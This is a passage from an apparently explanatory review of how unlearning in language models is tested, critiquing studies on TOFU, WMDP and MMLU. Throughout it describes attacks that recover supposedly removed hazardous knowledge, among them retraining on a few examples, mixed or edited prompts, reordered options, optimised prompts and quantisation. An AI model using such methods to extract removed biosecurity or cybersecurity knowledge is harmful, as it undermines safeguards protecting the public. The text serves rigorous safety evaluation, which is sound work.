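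TOFU's retain model can provide this comparison. WMDP usually has no such model, but the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text can substitute at their size. The comparison might not change the conclusion about RMU, since a rise of more than 30 points from five examples is a lot for cues to explain, and the biology questions differ from TOFU's. But Łucki and colleagues' result can't rule out cues, especially on a test where choosing the longest option scores 46%.

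The format of the retraining data also matters. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with full texts, then retrained each on both kinds of data. Scores tended to recover from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who uses the other format may see little recovery and overestimate how well the model has forgotten.

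O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's biology texts to make the information wrong, and added these texts to the last stage of training. Surprisingly, fine-tuning a filtered model on them often raised its WMDP score, although false statements should not teach a model the correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit patterns in the answer options. They offer a similar explanation for an attack that altered a model's internal activations, using changes fitted to 32 questions. The attack raised scores when the models chose among listed options, but not when the prompt omitted the options.

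Sondej and Yang provide some evidence that the cue might be the length of the options. They unlearned WMDP facts from Llama 3.1 8B and then retrained the model on different facts from the same field. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy recovered, compared with 14% of the other cybersecurity questions. At least part of the recovery may therefore have come from the model regaining its ability to guess rather than the unlearned facts. If so, the recovery makes their unlearning look worse than it was.

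The analysis is small and exploratory. Sondej and Yang kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, then dropped those on which Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random guessing. This left 203 cybersecurity questions, a fifth of which they held back for development. They showed Claude Opus 4.1 the questions and how far accuracy had recovered on each, and started looking at the answers after it suggested that the correct answer to the recovering questions tended to be the most detailed option. They therefore found the pattern in the same questions they use to support it. A longer answer also contains more for a model to recognise, so the association does not prove that the model was choosing by length. A tester could separate the two explanations by retraining the model in the same way and looking only at questions where the longest option is wrong. A model that had only relearned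 to favour long options would score below chance on these questions, while one that had recovered the facts would score above chance.

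## Small edits to the questions put to unlearned models

Instead of retraining an unlearned model before questioning it again, a tester can make a small change to the question. Thaker and colleagues tested only edits that an ordinary user might make, because they wanted to know whether unlearning works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They excluded misspellings, meaningless strings of characters, other languages and automated searches for weaknesses.

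### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues put a TOFU question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. In their example, the first question is which author was born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget), and the second is which author was born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember).

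A retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten authors, said that the first author was known for historical fiction and gave no name. It then named Ampomah correctly. An unlearned model should behave in the same way, but the two in the example did not:

- Preference optimisation trains a model to meet forget questions with phrases such as "I don't know". This model refused the whole prompt with "I'm not sure I can help with that."
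- ECO's classifier let the prompt through uncorrupted, and the model named both authors.

Both methods in effect made one decision for the entire prompt. This works when every prompt is wholly forbidden or wholly harmless, as in TOFU, but when a prompt mixes the two, the model either leaks forbidden information or fails to give an answer that it should have given.

Thaker and colleagues also scored the models' answers to the retained question by their word overlap with the true answer. Preference optimisation and ECO scored well when the question stood alone and much worse when it came with a forgotten one, usually because they treated the whole prompt as forbidden. ECO's leak in the example was therefore probably the less common failure. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget answers less probable, scored about the same in both settings, but lower than the other two methods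 did on single questions.

This steadiness is hard to interpret because the scores cover only the retained half of each prompt. A gradient-ascent model that had forgotten very little would look just as steady. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how often any of the methods leaked information about a forgotten author.

The comparison also lacks scores for the model before unlearning. Fine-tuning on single questions might have made the model worse at answering two at once, in which case unlearning would not have caused the whole drop. The retrained model's reply shows that a model can handle such a prompt, but it is only one example.

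### A virus among the options

The second experiment includes the missing control. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions, which an unlearned model should still answer, and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts WMDP supplies for unlearning. They left out 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the virus might have been an acceptable answer. In the remaining questions, the correct option was unchanged.

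They tested Zephyr-7B before unlearning, after RMU, and after a version of RMU with additional training meant to make it more robust. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 57% to roughly 29% across MMLU, and by nearly 30 points on college biology. The model with the additional training did even worse, scoring below chance in every category they report. The base model's accuracy generally rose.

A rise is expected because the edit makes one wrong option obviously wrong. Suppose the base model, which scores 58.1% on MMLU, always answers a share *s* of the questions correctly and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Then *s* + (1 − *s*)/4 = 0.581, so *s* is 0.441. If the edit leaves only three options to pick from, the score becomes 0.441 + 0.559/3, or 62.7%. An unlearned model with its general knowledge intact should also have gained a few points, so a fall of 28 points slightly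 understates the damage.

RMU's design suggests a cause. The model processes the whole prompt, including the answer options, before choosing a letter, so if "SARS-CoV-2" disturbs its activations, it could choose the wrong answer even to a question about plant cells. Outside benchmarks, a patient or a journalist may well mention the virus while asking about something harmless.

The below-chance scores suggest that the models may have chosen the inserted virus, "SARS-CoV-2", disproportionately often. That option is always wrong, so favoring it would push scores below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Counting how often each model chose it would help to distinguish this explanation from random guessing.

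### Are all tests this fragile?

Thaker and colleagues consider the objection that every test of a language model is brittle, so a fall in score after an edit is not specific to unlearning. They accept that translating a question, reordering its options or changing its type affects ordinary models too. But they reply that the stakes are higher for unlearning, that unlearning can make models more sensitive to edits, and that their edits have a systematic effect, either revealing forgotten information or destroying retained knowledge.

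The base model's scores allow a direct test of whether unlearning made the model more sensitive. The quantity that matters is the difference between two changes:

$$\Delta = (\text{unlearned}_{\text{edited}} - \text{unlearned}_{\text{original}}) - (\text{base}_{\text{edited}} - \text{base}_{\text{original}})$$

If general brittleness explained the result, both versions of the model would lose about the same number of points and Δ would be near zero. RMU lost 28 points, so if the base model gained five, as in the calculation above, Δ would be −33, which is too large a gap for general brittleness to explain.

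This is good evidence that RMU made Zephyr-7B fragile in one particular way, but it does not show that unlearning in general makes models fragile. The second method is a variant of the first, so the experiment essentially tests one approach on one model. Thaker and colleagues also chose a term that was likely to cause trouble, and their result does not show how the RMU model responds to a new order of options or a different instruction.

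The experiment also lacked a harmless term for comparison. If an out-of-place option such as "Baroque architecture" had lowered RMU's score just as much, the cause would be a general loss of robustness, whereas a drop only with terms from the unlearning texts would mean that the method was reacting to particular words. Testing the base model can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither kind of option should affect its score much.

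### Rewording and translation

Rewording a question does not change its subject. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had GPT-5 write eight questions about each of several hundred claims from scientific papers, some of them retracted. They divided the questions into two sets that cover the same claims in different words. They then had the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning in four of their runs. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on retained data, and this version of NPO also trains on retained data.

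| Model and subject | Method | Unlearned questions | Reworded questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | Gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | Gradient difference | 71.9 → 55.8 | 56.5 → 56.1 | 64.8 → 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | NPO | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 64.8 → 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted papers | NPO | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

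In the first two rows, the model's score fell on the questions used for unlearning but barely fell on the reworded ones. A tester who reused the unlearning questions would have reported a 36-point drop for OLMo, although a user asking about the same claims in other words would hardly have noticed a change.

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting barely transfers to reworded questions. Their NPO results for Llama in the last two rows contradict this, because scores fell at least as much on the reworded questions as on the originals. But MMLU scores also fell by 14 to 17 points in those runs, so part of the apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model. Llama's score on retained questions from the same medical papers rose from 82.7% to 94.5%, which suggests otherwise, but the training on retained questions could have produced that rise even if the model was damaged elsewhere.

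Results from translated questions need more careful interpretation, because a change in how a model writes can look like recovered knowledge. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with NPO how type VI secretion systems (structures that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells) differ from similar ones. The model produced only repeated symbols in English but wrote fluent sentences in Spanish, which they take as proof that it still reveals the knowledge. However, the Spanish reply they print is about a woman's operation to remove tumours and never mentions secretion systems. It shows that NPO damaged the model's writing less in Spanish, but not whether the model retained the answer.

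### A broken model and the answer key

Liao and colleagues also publish scores that illustrate a problem with option letters. They report an unlearning score on WMDP's biology questions, where higher is better. The score is evidently the percentage of questions the model gets wrong, since RMU's score of 68.8 and the 31.2% accuracy that RMU's creators reported add up to 100.

Gradient ascent and gradient difference share both the highest score, 75.96, and an MMLU accuracy of 26.89%. Two separately trained models are unlikely to get exactly the same number of questions right on both tests by chance. The most likely explanation is that both were so damaged that they answered every question with the same letter. In free writing, the gradient-difference model produced strings of slashes and asterisks even when asked when the State of Israel was established.

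If the model always picks the same letter, its unlearning score of 75.96 reflects only that this letter is correct on 24.04% of the biology questions. Without changing the model, a tester could raise the score to 100 by rearranging the options so that the right one never had that letter, or lower it to 0 by making sure the right one always did.

A skewed answer key can also hide knowledge that a model has kept. Suppose one damaged model answers A to every question. Another answers A to 80% of the questions, regardless of content, and answers the other 20% correctly. If A is the correct answer for a share *k* of both the 80% and the 20%, the first model's accuracy is *k* and the second's is 0.2 + 0.8*k*.

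| Questions with A correct | Always A | Mostly A, with some knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 25% (balanced key) | 25% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 52% |

Suppose two models choose A on every four-option question they can't answer. The first can't answer any of the questions, and the second can answer a fifth of them. If A is correct on 10% of the questions, the second model scores 28%, which many papers would call near-random. If A is correct on 40%, the first model scores 40%, the same score the second gets when each letter is correct equally often. Ordinary tests for token bias avoid this problem by asking each question four times, with the correct option at a different letter each time. The first model then scores 25% and the second 40%.

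WMDP's biology answer key seems close to balanced, at least for the letter these models favoured, so the error on the full test should be small. It can be much larger on a short forget set or on the questions left after filtering. The retain score also gives some protection, but not against a model that favours one letter only on hazardous questions.

### Every order of ten questions

Paul and colleagues tested option order more thoroughly, but with only ten four-option questions. They asked each one with its options in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 240 prompts. The model answered 227 correctly (94.6%) before unlearning and 114 (47.5%) afterwards. They report that accuracy fell whatever the position of the correct option, and conclude that a new preference for one position is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

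The total supports them to some extent. Each option appears beside each letter in 6 of the 24 orders, so a model that always gave the same letter would get 60 of the 240 prompts right, far fewer than 114. But very different models could score 114. A model that knew three of the ten answers in every order and gave a fixed letter for the other seven would score 3 × 24 + 7 × 6 = 114. A model that answered each question correctly in 11 or 12 of the 24 orders would score about the same. The first model has lost seven facts completely, while the second can still produce all ten, and a user who asked it again with the options rearranged would often get the right answer. Results for each question would distinguish these cases, but Paul and colleagues give only the totals.

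They also treat the stable answers before unlearning as a sign that the model knew the content of the questions. The result rules out a fixed preference for one letter, but not reliance on cues such as the length of the options, which would be present in all 24 orders. The fall might also partly reflect damage to how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general, since the same test wasn't run on retained questions to check for this.

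### Wrong in one order, right in the others

A model that answers a question wrongly in the original order can still answer it correctly in another order. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) looked for such cases in models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMBench, and then tried to make it forget 100 of them. For comparison, they trained a second copy on only the other 900.

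Ordinary fine-tuning was a poor basis for the test because the model partly memorised particular questions with their options in a set order. Before unlearning, it scored 99% on the forget questions from MMBench, but only 88% when the options were reordered. The comparison model's score did not change. A reordered test would therefore have shown a fall of 11 points without any unlearning. After unlearning, Khan and colleagues found no sign of hidden knowledge in these models.

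They then trained new copies on several orders of each question, which made their knowledge depend much less on order. After unlearning, they took the forget questions that each model got wrong in the original order and calculated the share it got right in every other order they tried. The share was 25% on ScienceQA, compared with 6% for the comparison model, and 9% on MMBench, compared with 7%.

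The ScienceQA comparison is weak because the comparison model's 6% represents only one question. The model missed 18 of the 100 ScienceQA forget questions in the original order, and the 95% confidence interval for one case in 18 runs from about 0.1% to 27%, which includes the unlearned models' 25%. The 7% on MMBench also represents one question, out of 15.

The two groups of missed questions also differ in difficulty. The comparison model missed only questions it could not work out without training on them. An unlearned model misses easier ones too, including some that the comparison model answers from general knowledge. When it gets one of these right in another order, it may be using only general knowledge and nothing from the forget set. Counting only the questions that the comparison model gets wrong would avoid this problem, but there are just 18 of them, so the test would be very small.

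The description of the test is also inconsistent. According to the text, an answer had to be right in every rotated and reversed order, but a table caption suggests that only the reversed order counted for these models. The difference matters for models that strongly prefer one letter. With four options, a model that always answers A misses every question whose correct option is B, C or D. Reversing the options moves a correct answer at D to A, so if correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, the model would appear to recover a third of the questions it had missed. If it had to be right in every order, it would recover none.

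Khan and colleagues describe the extra correct answers as knowledge that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. Their data show that one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model can't answer the question. The data are only weak evidence that the model retained the training data it was meant to forget, because this part of the study used one backbone and one random seed.

Reordered copies of questions can also spoil a test. MMBench contains 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with its answer options in a different order. Khan and colleagues found that a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set, so a method has to both forget and remember the same questions. They removed the duplicates before running their own tests.

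### What to compare an unlearned model with

The ordinary testing practices of balancing placement, reporting results for each question and running the base model under every edit also apply to unlearned models, but the right comparison is different. On retained questions, an edit should affect the unlearned model about as much as it affects the base model. RMU clearly failed this test when the virus appeared among the options.

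The base model is the wrong standard for judging how stable an unlearned model's answers to forgotten questions should be. In ordinary models, answers change with the order of the options more often when accuracy is lower, so perfect unlearning should make the answers to forgotten questions less stable. Unlearning may also reveal a bias that the base model already had. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba on four models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. A base model above that range could have a position bias that becomes detectable only after unlearning lowers its accuracy, and a tester might then blame the unlearning method.

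As in retraining tests, a model that never learned the material is a better comparison for these questions. If there isn't one, a tester could use the base model on a subject where it scores as badly as the unlearned model does on the forget set. If reordering the options changes 60% of the base model's answers on that subject but only 20% of the unlearned model's answers on the forget set, the unlearned model is responding to something in the options, which may be surviving knowledge or a cue.

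Some prompts combine material the model should have forgotten with material it should have retained. Ordinary testing has no equivalent because it doesn't distinguish between the two. Testers need to score both parts of the reply, since a refusal withholds the retained answer and a full reply reveals the forgotten one. When a test puts a forbidden term in a harmless question, it also needs a control version with a harmless term.

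Thaker and colleagues have published their paired and edited questions, so developers can now train against them. For example, a classifier could learn to split a numbered list into separate questions and still fail on a single question about how two authors' books differ. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also include some unpublished questions, in formats that developers have not seen.

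## One unlearned model, several scores

The same unlearned model can also get different scores on the same questions, depending on how the tester marks its replies. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave WMDP's biology questions to two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, one made with RMU and the other with ELM. For each question, they checked whether the model's most probable next token was one of the four option letters and, if so, whether it was the right one. They also used letter scoring.

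### Replies that are not letters

The RMU model gave a valid letter on 36.9% of the questions, and 38.7% of those letters were correct. Its other replies began with something else, possibly a refusal, an explanation or gibberish. If the tester marks them all wrong, the model scores 0.369 × 0.387, or 14.3%. If the tester treats them as guesses worth a quarter of a point each, as Jang and colleagues do in their main comparison, the score is 14.3 + 63.1 × 0.25, or 30.1%. Letter scoring gives 30.2%.

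The ELM model nearly always gave a letter, so its three scores are close together:

| | RMU (%) | ELM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a valid letter | 36.9 | 94.0 |
| Valid letters that were correct | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| Score if other replies are wrong | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| Score if other replies are guesses | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Letter scoring | 30.2 | 30.2 |

Under the strictest marking, RMU scores 14.3% and ELM scores 28.6%, so RMU seems to have removed far more knowledge, but the models score about the same on the other two measures. Because the models give valid letters at different rates, random guessing would earn a strict score of 9.2% at RMU's rate and 23.5% at ELM's. Both models beat their own guessing baseline by about five points, so the gap between their strict scores comes almost entirely from how often they give a valid letter.

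Jang and colleagues see the 38.7% as some support for Doshi and Stickland's earlier hypothesis that unlearning mainly suppresses knowledge in the output and leaves it inside the model. If the RMU model were hiding answers by breaking the format, its letter probabilities should still favour the right option on the questions where it did so. But letter scoring on those questions gives 25.2%, which is chance, and Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearned models are unlikely to hide knowledge through the format of their answers.

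The 38.7% is still far above chance for a sample of about 470 questions. RMU may disrupt the model less on some questions, and on these the model both keeps to the format and uses whatever knowledge or cues it has left. The 470 questions may also be easier than the rest, so a tester would need the base model's accuracy on the same questions to judge how much the RMU model has lost.

The missing letters are an effect of unlearning. On a 100-question version of MMLU, the same RMU model gave a valid letter 95 times, so it can still follow the format on harmless subjects. Reporting the share of valid replies next to the accuracy would show this effect and take no extra work.

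### When the scoring method decides the verdict

Switching between letter scoring and text scoring can change the conclusion of a retraining test. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP biology. Accuracy tended to return to the base model's level under letter scoring, but under text scoring it did not, particularly for NPO. A tester who used only letter scoring would conclude that the knowledge had survived unlearning, while one who used only text scoring might conclude that it was gone.

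They also compared RMU and NPO on the first 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects, counting a success whenever a short addition to the prompt was enough to produce the right answer. The comparison came out differently depending on what the model had to produce:

- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three letters, both methods lowered the success rate slightly.
- When the correct letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, both methods lowered the rate a great deal, RMU a little more than NPO.
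- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the base model's.

The last result would mean that NPO had made the answers easier to get than before unlearning. But Feng and colleagues also summarized the same task by dividing the length of each answer by the length of the shortest addition that produced it, so a higher number means the answer was easier to get. On biology, the median fell from 2.50 for the base model to 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so by this measure both methods made the answers harder to get.

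Neither method targeted chemistry, so the chemistry questions serve as a retain set. RMU hardly changed both letter results on them, while NPO lowered both. Some of NPO's apparent forgetting is therefore probably general damage.

### Whether one success is enough

One response to such disagreements is to judge the model by its highest score. A model that fails to give a fact in one format may still give it in another, so a failure is weak evidence that the fact is gone. If the tester can rule out luck and cues in the options, a correct answer in any format proves that the model retained the knowledge and unlearning was incomplete.

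Feng and colleagues accept much of this. In their view, a model that can still produce the forgotten information in a different format has not truly unlearned it. But they object that the test itself may have supplied the information the model produces. Retraining data and solved examples both carry information, and in the TOFU experiment described earlier, training a model on some invented authors raised its score on others it had never been trained on. Feng and colleagues also found that an optimised prompt can raise the score of a model that has undergone no unlearning, so a rise after unlearning doesn't prove that the model still held the information.

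They suggest that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit in bits on how much information a test may add. Picking out one of four options takes two bits, so a complete answer key for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions takes 2,546 bits. A test that adds far less than that can't have supplied all the answers.

It could still have raised the score a lot. Following the four-word rule "Choose the longest option" gives 46% on those questions, and a model might pick up the rule from a few solved examples without learning any biology. Feng and colleagues describe their own counting methods as heuristic. A limit on bits also does not rule out a short hint that happens to be useful.

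The same problem affects their retraining result. The recovery under letter scoring could mean that the model never lost the knowledge and that text scoring failed to bring it out. It could also mean that the model had relearned how to choose from a list of options, which is of little use under text scoring, where the model never sees the options together. Retraining a model that never learned the material, and scoring it both ways, would help decide between the two.

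Feng and colleagues sum up their advice in two principles:

1. **Minimal information injection:** a test should not add information to the model.
2. **Downstream task awareness:** a test should reflect the ways in which people will use the model, including open-ended writing.

They recommend publishing a table of each unlearned model's results in every format. If a test finds memorised text, they would conclude that unlearning failed, but they would treat a test that finds none as inconclusive.

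The two principles can conflict. Covering more formats often means showing the model examples of how to answer in each, and those examples give it information too. More formats also give the model more chances to succeed by luck.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, adds no information about the forgotten material. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, quantised models that had unlearned text from the Harry Potter books. For the model unlearned with NPO, the score for knowledge of the forgotten text rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 at four bits, while the score for retained knowledge fell from 55.3 to 48.8.

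Rounding the weights cannot have given the model knowledge of a novel's plot, so Feng and colleagues' objection does not apply here. But part of the rise may have come from the model writing normally again, because a fluent wrong answer can share words with the right one. With RMU, the forget score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but the retain score also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the lower forget score does not by itself show better unlearning. On WMDP, where Fan and colleagues used letter scoring, quantisation changed both methods' scores by at most one point.

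### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using both multiple-choice and written answers to WMDP's biology questions. NPO scored 28% on multiple choice and RMU scored 27%, but their written answers differed considerably.

The letter probabilities show how two such different models can get the same score. NPO pushed all four letters down to nearly the same low probability, and the tokens ranked above them were meaningless. RMU left the letters at about their usual probabilities but changed which one was most likely. Letter scoring compares the four letters only with one another, so it can't distinguish the two models. On one sample question, the same wrong letter ranked highest for both. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a fragment that looks like a user name, and the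 RMU model wrote an irrelevant clause in recognisable English.

Fan and colleagues marked the written answers with another model, which checks whether a reply implies the correct answer. The score is the share of replies that do. Gibberish therefore counts as forgetting, just like a refusal or a plausible mistake. The methods related to NPO generally got the best forget scores on both tests.

Fan and colleagues guarded against this by adding written tests of general ability, in which the model follows instructions or solves mathematical word problems. NPO did much worse than RMU on these tests. When the researchers considered forgetting and general ability together, averaging over both kinds of test, RMU-related methods did better than methods that train a model to refuse, and NPO-related methods did worst.

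They are only partly right to argue that multiple-choice tests of general ability hide the damage NPO does. NPO's average score on three such tests was close to RMU's, but on MMLU alone NPO scored 46% and RMU 60%, a gap that a tester would notice.

Letter scoring ignores refusals, so it can make methods that train models to refuse look ineffective. In Fan and colleagues' tests, these methods did badly on multiple choice, but their results on written answers varied much more. The best of them on written answers, a form of preference optimisation, also left the model about as good as the original at following instructions and solving word problems.

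Fan and colleagues call their written test "open" question answering, but on WMDP the prompt still lists the four options. It also starts with two solved examples that show the model how to answer with a letter followed by the option's text. So the model doesn't have to recall anything, and it can use cues such as the options' length. The difference between its two WMDP scores mainly shows whether it can still write out a choice. A tester would have to remove the options to find out whether the model can produce the fact unaided.

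### Other wordings

Two studies from September 2026 measured how far forgetting extends to new wordings and to other languages.

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used facts about events after the release of Llama 3.1, which the model was unlikely to know already. They matched each of 800 facts to be forgotten with a similar fact to be kept. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with the same kind of fact about Hurricane Milton. Each fact had a main question and three rewordings, in ten languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the main questions in all ten languages, then applied six unlearning methods, each time using the main questions in a single language.

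Forgetting mostly carried over to the new wordings. On the forgotten facts, the average score on the rewordings was between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the main questions. Wording affected scores on the retained facts more, with gaps of up to 20.7 points. A tester who asked only the main questions would measure the forgetting fairly accurately but could overestimate how much the model had retained.

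This seems to contradict Paul and colleagues, who found that gradient difference lowered scores on the questions used for unlearning but barely changed scores on reworded versions. The strength of the unlearning may explain the different results. Paul and colleagues' gradient difference models still answered more than half of the unlearned questions correctly. Shao and colleagues' methods pushed the forget scores close to the bottom of the scale, where rewordings have little room to score lower. Shao and colleagues also averaged over many facts and three rewordings, so a single wording that brought back a particular fact would hardly affect their figures.

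Skow and colleagues found larger differences between individual wordings. They rewrote TOFU questions with 25 types of paraphrase and measured the average probability per token that the model gave to the correct answer. In one example, that probability after unlearning was 0.83 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name" and 0.62 when it was a question. Among the paraphrase types, changing a modal verb left the correct answers most accessible in all three model families they tested.

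The script can matter even more than the wording. In another of their examples, a model was trained to unlearn an author's genre using Hindi questions written in Roman letters. When the question was in Roman letters, the probability of the answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When the same question was in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. They chose these examples as illustrations, and a high probability doesn't guarantee that the model would write the answer. But the drop is hard to describe as removal of the fact, because it nearly disappears when the script changes.

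### Other languages

Shao and colleagues' first goal was to make the model forget a fact in every language after unlearning it in one. The table gives the word overlap, from 0 to 1, between replies and correct answers for four of the six methods. The retrained model is a copy they fine-tuned only on the facts to be kept. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Forgotten facts, language of unlearning | Forgotten facts, other languages | Retained facts, language of unlearning | Retained facts, other languages |
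|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retrained | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

They conclude that forgetting is incomplete across languages, because every method leaves a higher score in the other languages than in the language of unlearning. But comparison with their retrained model, which had never seen the facts, suggests that the methods on average made the model forget too much. The retrained model still scored 0.21, since wrong answers often share words with right ones, and all six methods averaged less than that in the other languages. The same holds for the two other measures in their main comparison.

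The retained facts support this reading. NPO and SimNPO seemed harmless when these facts were tested only in the language used for unlearning, but scores in the other languages fell by more than 40%.

However, the results behind these averages differ widely between pairs of languages. When gradient difference unlearned facts in Bengali, the score on English questions was still 0.52, but when it unlearned them in English, the score on Bengali questions was 0.01.

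Skow and colleagues covered 174 combinations of language and script, and usually taught each model its facts in one language only. They measured what was left after unlearning as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}.$$

Here $p_U$ is the probability of the correct answer in the unlearned model, $p_{FT}$ is the probability in the fine-tuned model before unlearning, and $p_O$ is the probability in a model that never saw the forgotten facts. *R* is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the one that never saw the facts. Each run was stopped once the share removed, 1 − *R*, averaged at least 95% across the languages used for unlearning, so that the methods could be compared at the same degree of forgetting.

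| Method | Removed in the language of unlearning (%) | Removed in other languages, average (%) | Other languages with at least 90% removed (%) | Left in the worst language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

(A figure above 100% means that the answer became less probable than in the model that never saw the facts.)

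RMU's forgetting was perfect on the usual single-language test, but fewer than one in five of the other languages came close to that. But the percentages can exaggerate how much a user could get out of the model. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the training language, but by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language. Keeping three-quarters of such a small gain may not be enough for the model to write the answer.

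The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest, because they stopped unlearning at different points. Applying Skow and colleagues' formula to the word-overlap scores gives removal of 111% to 134% in the language of unlearning for Shao and colleagues' six methods. Stronger unlearning should spread further into the other languages and damage more of the retained facts there. Shao and colleagues had also taught the facts in all ten languages, which may have affected how the forgetting spread.

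The second goal was to make the model forget facts in one language and keep them in the others. No method achieved this. With gradient difference, for instance, the score in the languages that should have kept the facts fell from 0.81 to 0.18.

### Testing the measures on known models

A tester can check a measure of forgetting by applying it to a model that has the knowledge and to one that never had it. If the two models get similar scores, the measure is useless. Otherwise, their scores show what to expect from a model with the knowledge and from one without it.

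Shao and colleagues' measure of similarity in meaning, which compares numerical representations of the reply and the correct answer, shows why this is necessary. In the other languages, SimNPO scored 0.55, compared with 0.57 for the model that never saw the facts and 0.87 for the model before unlearning. Without the 0.57 for comparison, a score of 0.55 might suggest that the model had kept more than half of the knowledge. Shao and colleagues point out that even the correct answers to two matched facts have a similarity of 0.48 to 0.50, because both may be, for example, the number of deaths in a hurricane.

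Skow and colleagues' formula puts such scores on a common scale. For SimNPO it gives

$$\frac{0.552 - 0.568}{0.873 - 0.568} = -0.05$$

for similarity in meaning and −0.08 for word overlap. The raw scores of 0.55 and 0.16 look like opposite verdicts, but both are slightly below the score of a model that never learned the facts.

A measure can pass the check on both known models and still give a wrong result for an unlearned one. Shao and colleagues also used membership inference, which is meant to detect whether a question was in the training data. They report the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten question ranks above one that no model had seen. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than guessing. Four versions of the method gave 0.93 to 0.97 for the model before unlearning and 0.44 to 0.48 for the retrained one, as expected.

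Gradient ascent then scored between 0.43 and 0.50, which makes it look almost like the retrained model, even though it had lost nearly all the facts it was supposed to keep. NPO scored 0.20 on one version, so the forgotten questions ranked below the unseen ones in 80% of pairs, and reversing the ranking would separate the two groups fairly well. NPO had made the answers to the forgotten questions unusually improbable, which made those questions stand out.

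Measures of what a model has kept can fail in the same way. Belebele is a multilingual multiple-choice reading test. In the experiments on forgetting in just one language, gradient ascent lowered the average Belebele score only from 80.9% to 78.7%. In the same runs, word overlap on the retained facts fell from 0.83 to 0.08 in the language used for unlearning.

The known models in these checks write normally and answer in the expected format, unlike many unlearned models. A more demanding check would add one model that has the knowledge but refuses to answer, and another that never had the knowledge but has practised on multiple-choice questions with the same cues. Letter scoring might well be accurate for the first model but not the second.
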